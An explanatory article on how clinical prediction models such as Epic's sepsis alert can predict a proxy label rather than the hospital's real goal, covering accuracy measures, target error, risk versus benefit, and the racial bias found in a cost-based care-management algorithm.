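# When a clinical AI model predicts the wrong thing: proxy targets, missed deterioration and false alarms

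## What the model predicts and what the hospital wants from it

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a particular condition. The data come from the electronic health record, where hospital staff enter vital signs, laboratory results, drug orders and notes. Hospitals use these models for many purposes, including scheduling and follow-up care, but the best-studied ones warn ward staff that a patient is in danger.

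Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the danger researchers have studied most. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates in *Sepsis Burden* (2026) that about 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and that at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care. Early treatment improves the odds, but Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress in sepsis prediction models* that the first signs are often misleading, especially in people who are old, have weak immune systems or have several other illnesses. Other models are designed to detect deterioration, which is a worsening from any cause in a hospital patient's condition that calls for urgent care. For these cases, many hospitals keep a rapid response team of nurses and doctors with critical-care training, who come to the bedside when ward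 staff call them.

In 2024, 71% of US acute-care hospitals reported using predictive AI within their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier, most often to predict the course of inpatients' illness. One product recurs throughout the research, the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a rebuilt one in 2022. In May 2025, 125 health-care organisations used the first version and 78 used the second, according to company figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals between them used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

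These hospitals presumably all want fewer patients to die of sepsis that nobody noticed in time. The software gives them a number based on patterns in old charts, and a lot has to go right before that number helps a patient.

### One alert, from the goal to the patient

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation, and an infection that nobody has noticed has begun in her abdomen. Her hospital bought a sepsis model because patients in her position sometimes die when staff recognise the illness late. Reducing these deaths is the *safety goal*, the change in patients' outcomes that the system is meant to achieve. An alert can help by getting patients treated sooner. The 2026 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to improve sepsis care, call for antibiotics within one hour when sepsis is highly probable and within three when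 it is only possible, according to *The evolution of sepsis care*, so an hour or two of warning is useful. But a hospital can be vague about its goal or have a different one. For example, its managers may buy the same software mainly to improve results on the government's sepsis quality measure.

Developers cannot directly predict which deaths earlier recognition would have prevented, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under faster care. They therefore choose a *target*, the quantity that the model will predict. For sepsis warnings, the target is usually whether the patient will develop sepsis within a certain window, which Mou and colleagues put at 4 to 24 hours. This target differs from the goal because it includes patients whose doctors are already treating them for infection, and a correct prediction about those patients gives the doctors no new information.

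Next the developer needs a *label*, a recorded value that stands for the target in each past patient's data. Charts don't reliably record exactly when sepsis began, so researchers write a rule. Wong and colleagues based theirs on Sepsis-3, the current consensus definition. Their rule counts an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first no more than 72 hours before the culture order or 24 hours after it. The patient becomes a case if a standard score of organ failure also rises by two points or more around that time. Under this rule, the woman on the surgical ward counts as having sepsis only if a doctor suspects infection and treats it. If she dies untreated, the data will record her as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves such cases out. The number of cases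 also depends on the rule. When Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital stays, the share with sepsis was 2.9%, 1.2% or 2.0%.

To train the model, an algorithm goes through many past stays and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Epic's second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, a large collection of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its developers chose its 66 inputs from 900 candidates. Patterns from one hospital may not hold at another, where the patients are sicker or the nurses chart differently, so Epic lets customers retrain the second version on their own records. Mass General Brigham, the Boston-area system that Dutta and colleagues studied, retrained it on about 250,000 stays.

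Once live, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Some patients have no usable score when they need one. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of septic stays at their four health systems for this reason.

The hospital then chooses a threshold, the score at which an alert appears. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for the evaluation in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The right threshold depends heavily on the site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study would have needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. A score of 22 would trigger an alert only at the first.

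Even if the woman's score crosses the alert threshold, the alert may reach the nurse late. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the median gap between an alert and the onset of sepsis was two hours. The alert may also not appear at all if somebody dismissed an earlier one and the software muted further alerts for the next few hours.

The staff then decide what to do. They might examine her, take blood, start antibiotics and fluids, watch her more closely, or call a senior doctor or the rapid response team. They might have suspected sepsis an hour ago, in which case the alert adds nothing. Or they might dismiss the alert because the last ten were useless, a habit researchers call alert fatigue.

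The last step is the patient's outcome. Prompt treatment saves some patients, but others would have recovered without it or die despite it, and every false alarm takes a nurse away from another patient. Automated screening is widely used, but *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* notes that it has not consistently improved sepsis care or patients' outcomes. If outcomes don't improve, a hospital that looks only at the model's accuracy cannot tell which step failed.

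### Accuracy on a ward of 1,000 patients

Most published figures about these models measure how well the score matches the label. A small invented example can define these figures: 1,000 patients pass through a ward, and 30 of them develop sepsis.

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If 30 of 1,000 patients have the condition and sensitivity is 60%, the model flags 18 of them and misses 12. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. If it is 90%, the model correctly leaves 873 of the other 970 patients unflagged and raises 97 false alarms.

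| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| No sepsis | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

The nurse who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 18 out of 115, or about 16%, so staff must check between six and seven flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The PPV is low despite a specificity of 90% because most patients don't have sepsis, and the 10% of them who are flagged by mistake far outnumber the patients who are flagged correctly. If 60 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would rise to about 28%.

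In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider PPV more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity and specificity because it is calculated among patients with an alert. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients grouped by outcome, which nobody yet knows when the alert appears. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading here because the model on this ward scores 89%, while a program that never raised an alert would score 97% despite detecting no cases.

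The invented ward is close to a real one. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second Epic model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, the model's sensitivity was 62%, its specificity 87.6% and its PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

Higher sensitivity usually means lower specificity. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites one sepsis model with 98% specificity and 26% sensitivity, and another with 64% specificity and 90% sensitivity. On the ward of 1,000, the first would find about 8 of the 30 septic patients and raise 19 false alarms, while the second would find 27 and raise 349 false alarms.

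Researchers often want a figure that does not depend on any one threshold, and they usually choose the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ward has 30 patients with the condition and 970 without it, which makes 30 × 970 = 29,100 such pairs. With an AUROC of 0.86, which Tuttle and colleagues found when they judged the model once per stay, it would rank about 25,000 of them correctly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a pooled AUROC of only 0.65 for the first Epic model, compared with the vendor's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Van Calster and colleagues warn that no AUROC, however high, makes a model useful by itself, because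 the measure does not account for the consequences of a miss or a false alarm.

The AUROC also doesn't measure *calibration*, which is whether the model's probabilities are right. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk should turn out to have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its estimates were divided by 100, the AUROC would not change, because the patients would still be in the same order. Yet a surgeon who followed the new estimates would advise against extensive surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, but Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

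### Two kinds of error

All of these measures compare the model's output with the label. A mismatch between the two is a *prediction error*. The 12 missed patients and 97 false alarms on the ward are prediction errors. Developers have well-tried ways of reducing them, such as training on more patients, using better inputs or choosing a stronger algorithm.

Now suppose the model flags all 30 labelled patients and nobody else, so it scores perfectly on every measure in the previous section. Suppose also that doctors had already begun treating 25 of the 30 before the alert, and that four other patients had sepsis which nobody recognised or treated. The label records those four as healthy, so the evaluation counts the model as correct when it doesn't flag them. The hospital gets five useful warnings, and none for the four patients who most needed one. This is *target error*, where a model predicts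 its label well but the label doesn't match what the hospital wants to predict. More data of the same kind will not help, because the model would only reproduce more closely a rule that counts untreated patients as not having sepsis.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, separates several ways a label can differ from what doctors want to know. Someone may enter a test result wrongly, or the test may miss the disease, and careful curation can fix such problems. A mismatch would remain even with perfect records, because doctors usually want to know something that records cannot contain, such as how a patient would fare if everyone received the same care. Records contain only what happened under the care each patient actually got.

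Tal argues that a model's stated accuracy should include an estimate of the distance between its label and its target. Physicists do this with atomic clocks. They do not treat any single clock as the true second, but estimate how far each one departs from the ideal definition and include that in its stated accuracy. One could object that machine learning sets out to predict the actual world, so a model that does this is accurate. Tal replies that this confuses the label with the thing it stands for. The argument is persuasive about what developers should tell hospitals, but the distance is much harder to estimate for sepsis than for a clock, because we have no comparable theory for estimating what would have happened to a patient who was untreated or treated differently.

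Target error is also easy to overlook. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from badly measured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. In the best-known case, a care-management algorithm predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical need, and so scored Black patients too low. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check.

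Extra information can even make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Take a model that predicts a proxy, and give it some additional inputs. Its average squared error on the true outcome changes by

V − 2C,

where V is the variance that the new inputs add to the predictions among patients who otherwise look alike, and C is the covariance, among those same patients, between the new predictions and the true outcome. If the proxy is the true outcome, C equals V and the error falls by V. If C is less than half of V, the error rises. The same inputs still improve predictions of the proxy, so a developer who tests only against the proxy will see progress.

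Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then looked for the effect in health-care data, using synthetic records that mimic those of real patients. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. However many places the care programme had, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

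Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, more information generally helps predict both. Missed sepsis cases are unlikely to be random in this way, because patients with atypical early signs, who would benefit most from a warning, are less likely to get a culture and antibiotics and so less likely to appear in the data as cases.

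## Stating the safety goal as something a model can predict

A hospital may want fewer deaths from late recognition of deterioration, but a developer cannot train a model on that goal. If the hospital writes down what the model should predict before anyone opens the data, it can compare that target with any column in the records that a developer is tempted to use because it looks close enough.

### Writing the target down first

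The goal "notice ward patients who are getting worse while there is time to help" is too vague to program. "Getting worse" could mean a slightly faster pulse or a cardiac arrest, and whether there is time to help depends on who responds and what they can do when they arrive.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they study a treatment from old records instead of running a randomised trial. One solution is to write the protocol for the trial they would ideally run, called the target trial, and then imitate it with the records. According to *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026), the protocol covers who is eligible, the treatment strategies and how patients are assigned to them, the outcome, when follow-up starts and ends, and which comparison the researchers will make. It must describe the treatment strategies in more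 detail than the PICO checklist (population, intervention, comparison, outcome) usually requires.

An alert that sends a nurse to the bedside is a kind of treatment, so similar headings work for it. A hospital might fill them in like this, with its own figures in place of these invented ones:

| Question | Answer for the ward |
|---|---|
| Who will act? | The rapid response nurse on duty |
| On which patients? | Adults on general wards, except those who have chosen comfort care only and those whom doctors are already treating urgently |
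| How early? | At least 2 hours, and at most 24, before the patient would become critically ill |
| With what intervention? | A bedside examination within 30 minutes, after which the nurse can start treatment, call a senior doctor or arrange intensive care |
| Compared with what? | Routine observations and the calls that ward staff already make |
| Judged by what outcome? | Death within 28 days |

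The answers depend on each other, so the people who will respond to the alerts need to help write them. Suppose the nurse works only in the daytime, and at 3 a.m. the alert goes to a junior doctor who covers several wards. Responding within half an hour is then unrealistic, and two hours' warning may be too little. Most evaluations would count a prediction made 20 minutes before a collapse as correct, even though it would come too late to help.

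The comparison determines which patients the alert can help, namely those whom staff would otherwise have noticed later or not at all. It is easy to leave out because it describes what happens without the model.

### Risk, need and benefit

The completed table asks how much a nurse's visit would lower a patient's chance of dying. Most models answer an easier question. They predict *risk*, the chance of a bad outcome under the care that patients usually get, or *need*, the chance that the patient's condition calls for urgent treatment. *Benefit* is the difference that the intervention would make. Consider three invented patients on a ward where the nurse has time for one visit:

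| Patient | Risk of death under usual care | Chance of needing urgent treatment | Fall in risk of death from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 88 with advanced cancer, likely to die soon whatever anyone does | 70% | 20% | 0 points |
| Man of 60 with severe pneumonia, whose doctors began treating him an hour ago | 25% | 95% | 1 point |
| Woman of 71 with an abdominal infection that nobody has noticed | 15% | 60% | 6 points |

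The nurse would go to the man with cancer if she followed a perfect model of risk, and to the man with pneumonia if she followed a perfect model of need. She would go to the woman only if she followed a model of benefit.

Real programmes can show the same mismatch. In the Northern California hospitals of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, case managers phone some patients after discharge to prevent readmissions. A model scores each patient on the morning of discharge, and those with at least a 25% predicted risk of readmission or death get the calls. An earlier analysis had suggested that the scheme worked somewhat less well for patients at higher risk. In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) used records of about 1.5 million stays from before and after the scheme began to estimate how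 much it helped different kinds of patient. They estimate that choosing patients by expected benefit instead of predicted risk could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions a year. The size of the gain is uncertain because the estimate comes from a statistical model of past records, and nobody had tried the new selection rule on patients.

The patients at highest risk may sometimes be the right ones to choose. In *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues (2019) studied patients in 49 British hospitals whom staff had assessed for a move to intensive care. Simply comparing patients who were moved with those who weren't would mislead, because doctors move the sickest patients, who die more often anyway. Doctors also move more patients when more beds are free, so Grieve and colleagues compared similar patients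 assessed on days with many free beds and days with few. Their estimates suggest that sicker patients benefit more. Transfer raised the estimated 28-day risk of death by 3.7 percentage points for patients with the lowest early warning score, 0, and lowered it by 25.4 points for those with a score of 19. However, the uncertainty is very large. The 95% interval runs from a 50.6-point fall to a 0.2-point fall for the sickest group, and from a 26-point fall to a 17-point rise for all patients together. A standard regression on the same patients, which adjusted only for recorded differences, gave an estimated 7.4-point increase in the risk of death from transfer.

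So a hospital can't assume that risk and benefit go together, or that they don't. It would have to estimate benefit directly, which is difficult because each patient either gets the intervention or does not. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by estimated benefit, using data from five randomised trials. Two of the trials were medical (a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, and acupuncture for headaches). People at higher risk gained more on average in most of the trials, but risk left much of the variation unexplained. When Sharma and Wilder gave their model partial information about the outcomes in advance, so that it could estimate benefit accurately, choosing by benefit did much better than choosing by risk. This held even when the estimates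 were biased, or when decision-makers cared most about those who were worst off. Without that advance information, the data in most of the trials were not rich enough to predict who would benefit.

A practical compromise for most hospitals is to write the target in terms of benefit, predict risk, and use the eligibility rules to remove patients for whom risk and benefit clearly differ. In the example, excluding patients already under urgent treatment removes the man with pneumonia. Unless he has chosen comfort care, the man with cancer stays on the list, and the nurse would still visit him before the woman.

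### What the records cannot contain

Deterioration, need and benefit are what social scientists call constructs, concepts that nobody can measure directly. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures its construct. A label can have low construct validity because it misses part of the concept or picks up something unrelated to it.

Transfer to intensive care, an obvious label for deterioration, misses patients who got worse and died on the ward. It also depends on how full the intensive care unit is. Grieve and colleagues compared matched groups of patients and found that doctors transferred 43% when many beds were free and 33% when few were. If transfer were the label, some of these patients would count as deteriorating only because a bed was free.

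Tal uses the term *target specification bias* for the mismatch between what would happen under a given course of care and what did happen, which remains even in perfect records. In his main example, from the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. The network did well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned a rule that having asthma made pneumonia patients *less* likely to die. The likely explanation was that doctors knew asthma was dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. The deaths were counted correctly and the prediction was right about past patients, but a hospital that followed it would have given asthma patients low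 priority for the care that was keeping them alive.

The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everybody received the same care. More records from the same hospital would not have exposed the error, because its doctors would have kept treating asthma patients differently. A better label would not have solved the problem either. Tal therefore distinguishes it from ordinary proxy bias, such as using cost to stand for medical need, which developers can reduce by choosing another data column.

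The same reasoning applies to diagnoses. A doctor deciding whether to test a patient wants to know what a timely and accurate test would find, but the chart contains only the results of tests somebody ordered. Tal suggests that designers ask what the labels in the data reflect, what they are meant to reflect, and how that differs from the target as the model's users define it. He thinks developers rarely ask the last question. Answering it requires clinical judgement, because somebody has to decide which circumstances to hold constant, and doctors, managers and patients may disagree.

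"The same care for everybody" is a vague standard that needs adapting for a ward alert, which adds a visit to usual care. As long as usual care stays much the same, old records show how patients would fare without the extra visit, but not how the visit would change their outcomes. An ordinary prediction model does not estimate outcomes under a chosen treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes one attempt to build a model that does.

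Caruana's problem arises again when staff rely on *low* scores. A patient's recorded risk may be low because nurses were checking her every hour. If staff checked her less often because of the score, they would remove the care that was keeping her safe.

### How projects settle for another goal

Developers often know that their label falls short. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) investigated why developers build the model anyway. In August 2024, the researchers searched Scopus and PubMed for recent papers on decision-support tools that use the free text in patients' records. They got 72 results and removed duplicates and papers that did not describe how such a tool was developed, which left ten core articles.

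For each article, they took the clinical goal and the tool's intended function from the introduction. They used these to work out an "ideal target variable", which specified what the model should predict and who or what should supply the labels. A tool meant to find undiagnosed illness, for example, needs labels that do not depend on existing diagnoses. They then compared this ideal with the variable the developers had used.

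Three of the ten designs failed the comparison, and in all three the developers started with a dataset they already had. One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official priority criteria, but trained its model on past decisions that did not always follow those criteria. Another wanted to detect depression in cancer patients because doctors were missing it. Its labels came from recorded diagnoses, so the patients doctors had missed were labelled as not depressed.

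The third team wanted to match patients with lower back pain to the best treatment. A model can learn to do this only from data on how patients fared after different treatments, and the dataset had no follow-up. It contained questionnaires, health records and the treatment each patient had been referred to, so the team trained its model to predict the referral. If clinicians had been referring some kinds of patient to the wrong treatment, the model would learn to do the same. The developers acknowledged that they could not tell whether a referral was right or whether the treatment had worked, and said that future long-term studies would have to collect those data.

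They continued because they also wanted to measure how much the text of the records improved the model's predictions. Any label works for that, provided both versions of the model use the same one. Kernahan and colleagues point out the unstated assumption that the improvement would carry over to the right label. It may not, since Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that extra inputs can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the true outcome. Yet the original paper's abstract concluded that the text made models more accurate at "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", which this model had never learned to do.

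The other two teams also substituted a goal. Both had hoped to make decisions better and faster, but when the data could not support better decisions, they went ahead with faster ones. Neither discussed whether speeding up a flawed process was worthwhile on its own. Academic developers have a further reason to finish a model, because they may be able to publish it whether or not it would help a clinic.

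We can't estimate how common the problem is from three out of ten, because the sample is tiny and Kernahan and colleagues could judge the datasets only by what each paper disclosed. The three teams they identified had all discussed the weakness openly, so a paper that disclosed less would have been more likely to pass.

Interviews give a view of the same choices from the inside. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, spoke to 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen what to predict. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever is at hand. The interviewers also set an exercise. The health-care participants were to imagine building a model for emergency-department triage that would pick out patients with high "medical acuity", and they could choose among five recorded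 outcomes:

- admission to hospital
- a return to the emergency department within three days
- death in hospital
- a stay of 12 hours or longer
- admission to intensive care within 12 hours

None of these is the same as acuity. One participant said a patient might spend 12 hours in the department for reasons unrelated to how sick they were, such as crowding or a staff shortage.

In their own projects, participants weighed validity against how well the model could predict the outcome, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether it would work elsewhere. They relaxed validity most readily. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue. Nobody described a comparable cut-off for validity, which no single number measures. One researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, then switched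 to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new outcome. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for the clinic.

### When a compromise is defensible

One could object that this asks too much, because hospitals record data to treat and bill patients, no dataset contains the ideal target, and a team that waited for one would never build anything. Guerdan and colleagues are sympathetic, arguing that forcing data scientists to fix every choice before seeing the data would prevent the trial and error through which they find workable, sometimes ingenious, solutions. Kernahan and colleagues give more weight to the risks of proceeding, since a team that builds with poor labels while it waits for better ones may waste its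 time or put an ineffective tool into use.

The two papers differ less in what they recommend. Guerdan and colleagues found that standards slipped as projects went on, and suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they start. Kernahan and colleagues want teams to define in advance both success and the signs that they should stop. Both proposals leave developers free to experiment while making it harder for them to lower their standards unnoticed.

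Whether a compromise is acceptable depends mostly on which cases the label gets wrong. One of the interviewed data scientists worked with vets to define animal diseases, revised the definitions 20 or 30 times, and accepted that about 10% of cases would still be wrong. That is tolerable if the errors are scattered and the stakes are modest. Another was building a model to find patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The model predicted test results accurately, but its accuracy figures didn't show that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the model was meant for everyone who came in. When the data scientist realised this, the team looked for a way round it, found none, and dropped the project.

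Stopping was the right decision, because the patients missing from the data were the ones the model was supposed to find. The depression model has the same fault, and so does a sepsis model that learns only from patients whom doctors suspected and treated. A developer can defend an imperfect label more easily after checking it against a better measure in a smaller group, for example by having clinicians review a sample of charts that includes patients with no diagnosis. This fits Tal's view that a stand-in is good enough when its relationship to the target is stable and well enough understood. Whether a label is adequate also depends on its use. A rough label may be enough for deciding who gets one extra nursing visit, but far too weak for deciding who can safely go without.

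### One score, several jobs

Even when a target is carefully written for one use, staff often find other uses for the model's predictions. *Beyond prediction* (Keim-Malpass, Moorman and colleagues, 2023) describes this at the University of Virginia, where a system called CoMET has displayed patients' risk of events such as sepsis and emergency intubation since 2015. Clinicians there also use the scores to judge whether a treatment is working, whether a patient is ready to go home, and how sick a whole unit is. The paper compares this to prescribing a drug for a condition it hasn't been formally studied for.

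It supports the practice, and one of its cases shows the appeal. A transplant patient's score rose while he was on antibiotics, so his doctors checked whether the infection was resistant. It was, and the score fell after they changed the drug. But the evidence is three short vignettes about cases that went well, with no count of the times a score misled somebody. Two of the authors work for the company that makes CoMET.

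Keim-Malpass and colleagues are more critical of what they call an extreme version, in which hospitals use a model trained on one event as a general measure of deterioration. Their examples are the Rothman Index, trained on death within the next 12 months; eCART, trained on cardiac arrest on the wards; and TREWScore, trained on septic shock in intensive care. Death within a year is a very different target from a deterioration that a nurse could reverse tonight. A model that accurately predicted death within a year would give the 88-year-old man with cancer a high score every day of his stay.

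Judging readiness for discharge is the riskiest of the new uses at Virginia. In the paper's example, a 73-year-old man recovering from a heart procedure went home two days after his score dropped from nearly six times the usual risk to less than twice. The model had learned from hospital patients with monitors attached and nurses nearby, so a low score meant that such a patient was unlikely to have an emergency in the hospital. It didn't measure whether he would be safe at home over a longer period, with different care and nobody watching a monitor. A hospital using the score this way would have to fill in the table again for discharge and test the score against the new answers.

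## Choosing a label and testing it against the goal

Once a hospital has written down what a model should predict, someone has to choose a column in the records to represent it. The best-documented case of this choice going wrong comes from care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments for people with several long-term illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

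### An accurate prediction of cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the largest of these tools. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later records from a large academic hospital, a level of access that outside researchers rarely get to a commercial algorithm. The records covered insured patients between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

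The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that tested the model for racial bias by comparing its scores with costs, the label it was trained to predict, would have found almost none.

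Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

Both findings hold because health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. They spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Possible reasons include trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts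 spending accurately tends to rank a Black patient below a White patient who is just as ill.

To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap, but a retrained model would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no model has in advance. The simulation also brought in no sick White patients from below the threshold.

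### Changing only the label

In a second experiment, closer to what a developer could do, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, each with a different label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

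| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

For each label, the model trained on it performs best, but the other two come close. The racial make-up of the selected group varies much more, with almost twice as many Black patients under the chronic-conditions label as under total cost. A developer who compared only predictive performance would find all three models usable and miss how differently places are allocated under each.

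Cost was an understandable choice of label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better label, even for a manager who cared only about savings.

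Optum, which developed the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company said that the cost model was one of many things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The hospital's records give this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Filling the same number of places at random from each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

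Counting chronic conditions has faults too. A person who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses, as Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators. The count also measures patients' need rather than how much the programme would help them. Health systems assume that the neediest patients will benefit most, but the label-swap experiment did not test that.

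### What has been done about cost models

When Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the developer, it repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 people. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the inputs and training method unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a future version.

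According to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. They demanded that the company stop using it or produce evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A competitor, Milliman (2020), tested its own risk models for racial bias with similar measures. Those models do not use past costs as an input, because heavy spending sometimes reflects poor care more than illness. Removing that input is a different remedy from changing the label, since a model can still learn to predict cost from diagnoses and prescriptions.

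US rules on discrimination by clinical algorithms have been both tightened and loosened. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", and hospitals had to comply by May 2025. By then, the American College of Radiology was describing HHS's enforcement plans as unclear. The National Law Review notes that HHS justified the rule with examples of tools that take race as an explicit input, which the cost algorithm did not. The cost algorithm better fits the legal idea of disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 final rule that ended the use of that test to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes.

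Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what label a vendor used. Developers of certified record software must currently supply detailed information about the predictive tools that come with it, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule from HHS's health technology office (ASTP/ONC), would remove these "model card" requirements completely. If it takes effect, a hospital would do well to ask about the label in its purchase contract.

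### When the label depends on a doctor's suspicion

Acute illness isn't recorded in a single data column as cost is, so developers identify it with rules that rely heavily on what staff did. The Sepsis-3 rule requires cultures and antibiotics, so it misses sepsis that nobody suspected, as with the woman on the surgical ward. It can also wrongly count a patient as septic if they got cultures and antibiotics as a precaution and their kidneys were failing because of heart disease.

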